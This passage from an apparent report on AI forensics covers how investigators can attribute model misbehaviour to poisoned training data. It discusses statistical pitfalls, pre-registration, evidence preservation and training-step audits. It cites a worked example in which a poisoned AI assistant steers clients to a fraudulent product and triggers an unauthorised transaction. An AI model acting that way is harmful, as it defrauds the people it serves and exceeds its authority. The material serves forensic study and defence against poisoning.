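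How sure a review team needs to be that the flagged documents caused the behaviour depends on the decision. At a probability of 15%, the team can reasonably leave them out of the next training run, since that removes only 400 documents out of 10 billion. But 15% is too low to justify publicly accusing the people who wrote them.

### Testing a suspect on the runs that picked it

Investigators invalidate the calculation above if they use the same training runs to choose a suspect and to test it. Suppose they train 20 replicas, each on a random half of 1,000 candidate sets, and pick the set whose presence goes with the most false answers. Even if none of the sets has any effect, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing an association strong enough to give p = 0.001, so the best of them will probably look about that good. A p-value of 0.001 calculated for that set from the same 20 models is therefore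 worthless as evidence against it.

Attribution can bring in the same error less visibly. A model's scores partly reflect its seed. If investigators rank documents using three replicas and then reuse those replicas as the full-data arm, some documents will rank highly because of quirks in those runs, and the investigators will count those quirks as evidence. The measured effect will tend to be too large and to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

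Choices about measurement have a similar effect. An investigator could try the false-answer rate, the probability of the first token and the loss on the whole reply, each on two sets of prompts. If these six tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would implicate an innocent set of documents 26% of the time.

To fix this, investigators can search freely first, then write down one hypothesis and test it on new models. In the invented case, they might register this hypothesis: "Removing these 400 documents will lower the average false-answer rate on these 1,000 prompts by at least 31 points, and every model trained without them will have a lower rate than every model trained with them." They should also fix the number of seeds per arm, how the seeds are drawn, and how crashed runs are handled. They can give a time-stamped copy of the plan to a third party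 before training starts. With five new models per arm, an innocent set of documents then has at most a 1 in 252 chance of passing, however many sets the investigators searched to find it.

Registration works only if the investigators report the result whatever it is. If they register a second suspect after the first one fails, they have to report both.

In a design by Sardianos and colleagues, before any incident, whoever deploys a system seals and publishes a profile of what it will record and which thresholds will count. A tribunal can then tell evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing. A developer could do the same for training by declaring in advance which data, checkpoints and seeds it will keep.

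### A forensic model that leans on attribution

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's forensic process model of August 2026 organises an investigation by what the investigator can access. A white-box investigator has the AI model's weights and training data, a grey-box investigator has the logs and settings of a deployed system, and a black-box investigator has only inputs and outputs. For each level, they set out what the investigator can collect, preserve, analyse and report.

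Their running example is a financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The provider of the underlying model uses training data attribution to link the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, which the report grades as a high-confidence finding. The firm compares its logs with the documents the assistant had looked up and finds that a suspicious entry in those documents doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can only send prompts to a model that has since changed, so its finding is low-confidence.

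The high grade seems inconsistent with the paper's warning against treating attribution as proof, and with its caution that the results are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently.

There is a case for the "high" grade. The suspects were in fine-tuning data, where attribution has worked best. In the two-cue backdoor experiment, one method placed most of the poisoned examples in the top 10% of its ranking. The firm's test also weakened a rival explanation, the corrupted entry. The grade may only be relative, since the provider knows more than the firm or the regulator.

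The case against it is stronger. The same experiment gave results close to chance when the researchers chose a different method or measure, and in a real incident nobody knows which choice is right. Honest examples about the same financial product could also score highly. The grade is based on the investigator's access, but access determines only which tests are possible, and the provider in the example did not run the best one. That test is to remove the suspect examples and retrain ten times, which would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices assumed earlier because the examples were in fine-tuning data. The provider also has an interest in the result, since a saboteur would embarrass it less than a badly chosen reward. On attribution alone, "medium" would be generous for the claim that the examples caused the steering. Calling them "poisoned" also implies intent, which no score supports.

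Dehghantanha and Homayoun present the workflow as a framework that nobody has yet validated on a collection of real investigations. The workflow is more useful as a guide to preserving evidence. Data that exists only while the system runs, such as the text the model was processing when it answered, disappears first, so investigators should collect it first. Training data lasts longest and is often the most informative about poisoning, but it usually stays with the developer, and the people who were harmed can't get it.

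### What outsiders need to check a developer's result

Abebe and colleagues discuss eight validation studies of one forensic DNA program, seven of them co-written by the chief executive of the company that sells it. They argue that the defence should be able to run such software on inputs it chooses and judge the results by its own measures, because reading the source code gives little idea of how often the program is wrong.

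An author accused of poisoning a model should be able to request further tests as well as read the developer's report. If she wrote 12 of 400 suspected pages, she could ask for a run that removes only those 12, or for the attribution scores of honest pages that mention the same phrase. She would also want runs with new seeds that the developer did not pick. These tests require the developer to have kept the training data as it stood after filtering, the order in which the model was trained on it, the code and settings, the seeds and the saved checkpoints.

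To preserve the training data, investigators normally record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash taken after the incident proves that nobody has altered the data since then, but a developer who wanted to blame a saboteur could have added 400 documents to the archive the day before it was hashed. A hash published before training rules out later additions, but doesn't prove that the model trained on that archive.

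To establish that, someone has to repeat some of the training. In earlier methods, the auditor retrains segments of the run and compares the results with the developer's saved checkpoints, which requires the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter check on single steps. The developer hands over the weights before and after a step, along with the batch of data and the settings. The auditor starts from the earlier weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or layers of the network, and measures the distance between her weights and the developer's. She rejects the step if that distance is larger than the distances between her own repeated runs. One check is three times faster than a training step.

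Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and report reliable detection when at least 10% of a batch was poisoned. If the invented model trained on batches of 10 million tokens, one suspect document would be 0.01% of its batch, and nobody has shown that the check would detect such a document being swapped in or left out. Checking every step would take about a million GPU-hours and the weights from each of a million steps, about 140 petabytes in total. An auditor arriving after the incident would have to work with whichever checkpoints survive.

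The check also can't find poison in data that the developer declares honestly. If the 400 documents were in the declared batches all along, every step correctly passes, because the auditor is checking whether the archive is genuine. Retraining is still needed to test how the archive affected the model.

An outsider can't get any of this evidence from a closed model without the developer's consent or a court order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for asking a provider to disclose it, and that the provider may update or retire the model before anyone asks. They call for a time-stamped, verifiable record linking each observed answer to the model version that produced it. Without one, a regulator testing the model in December may unknowingly test a different version from the one that gave the false answer in June.
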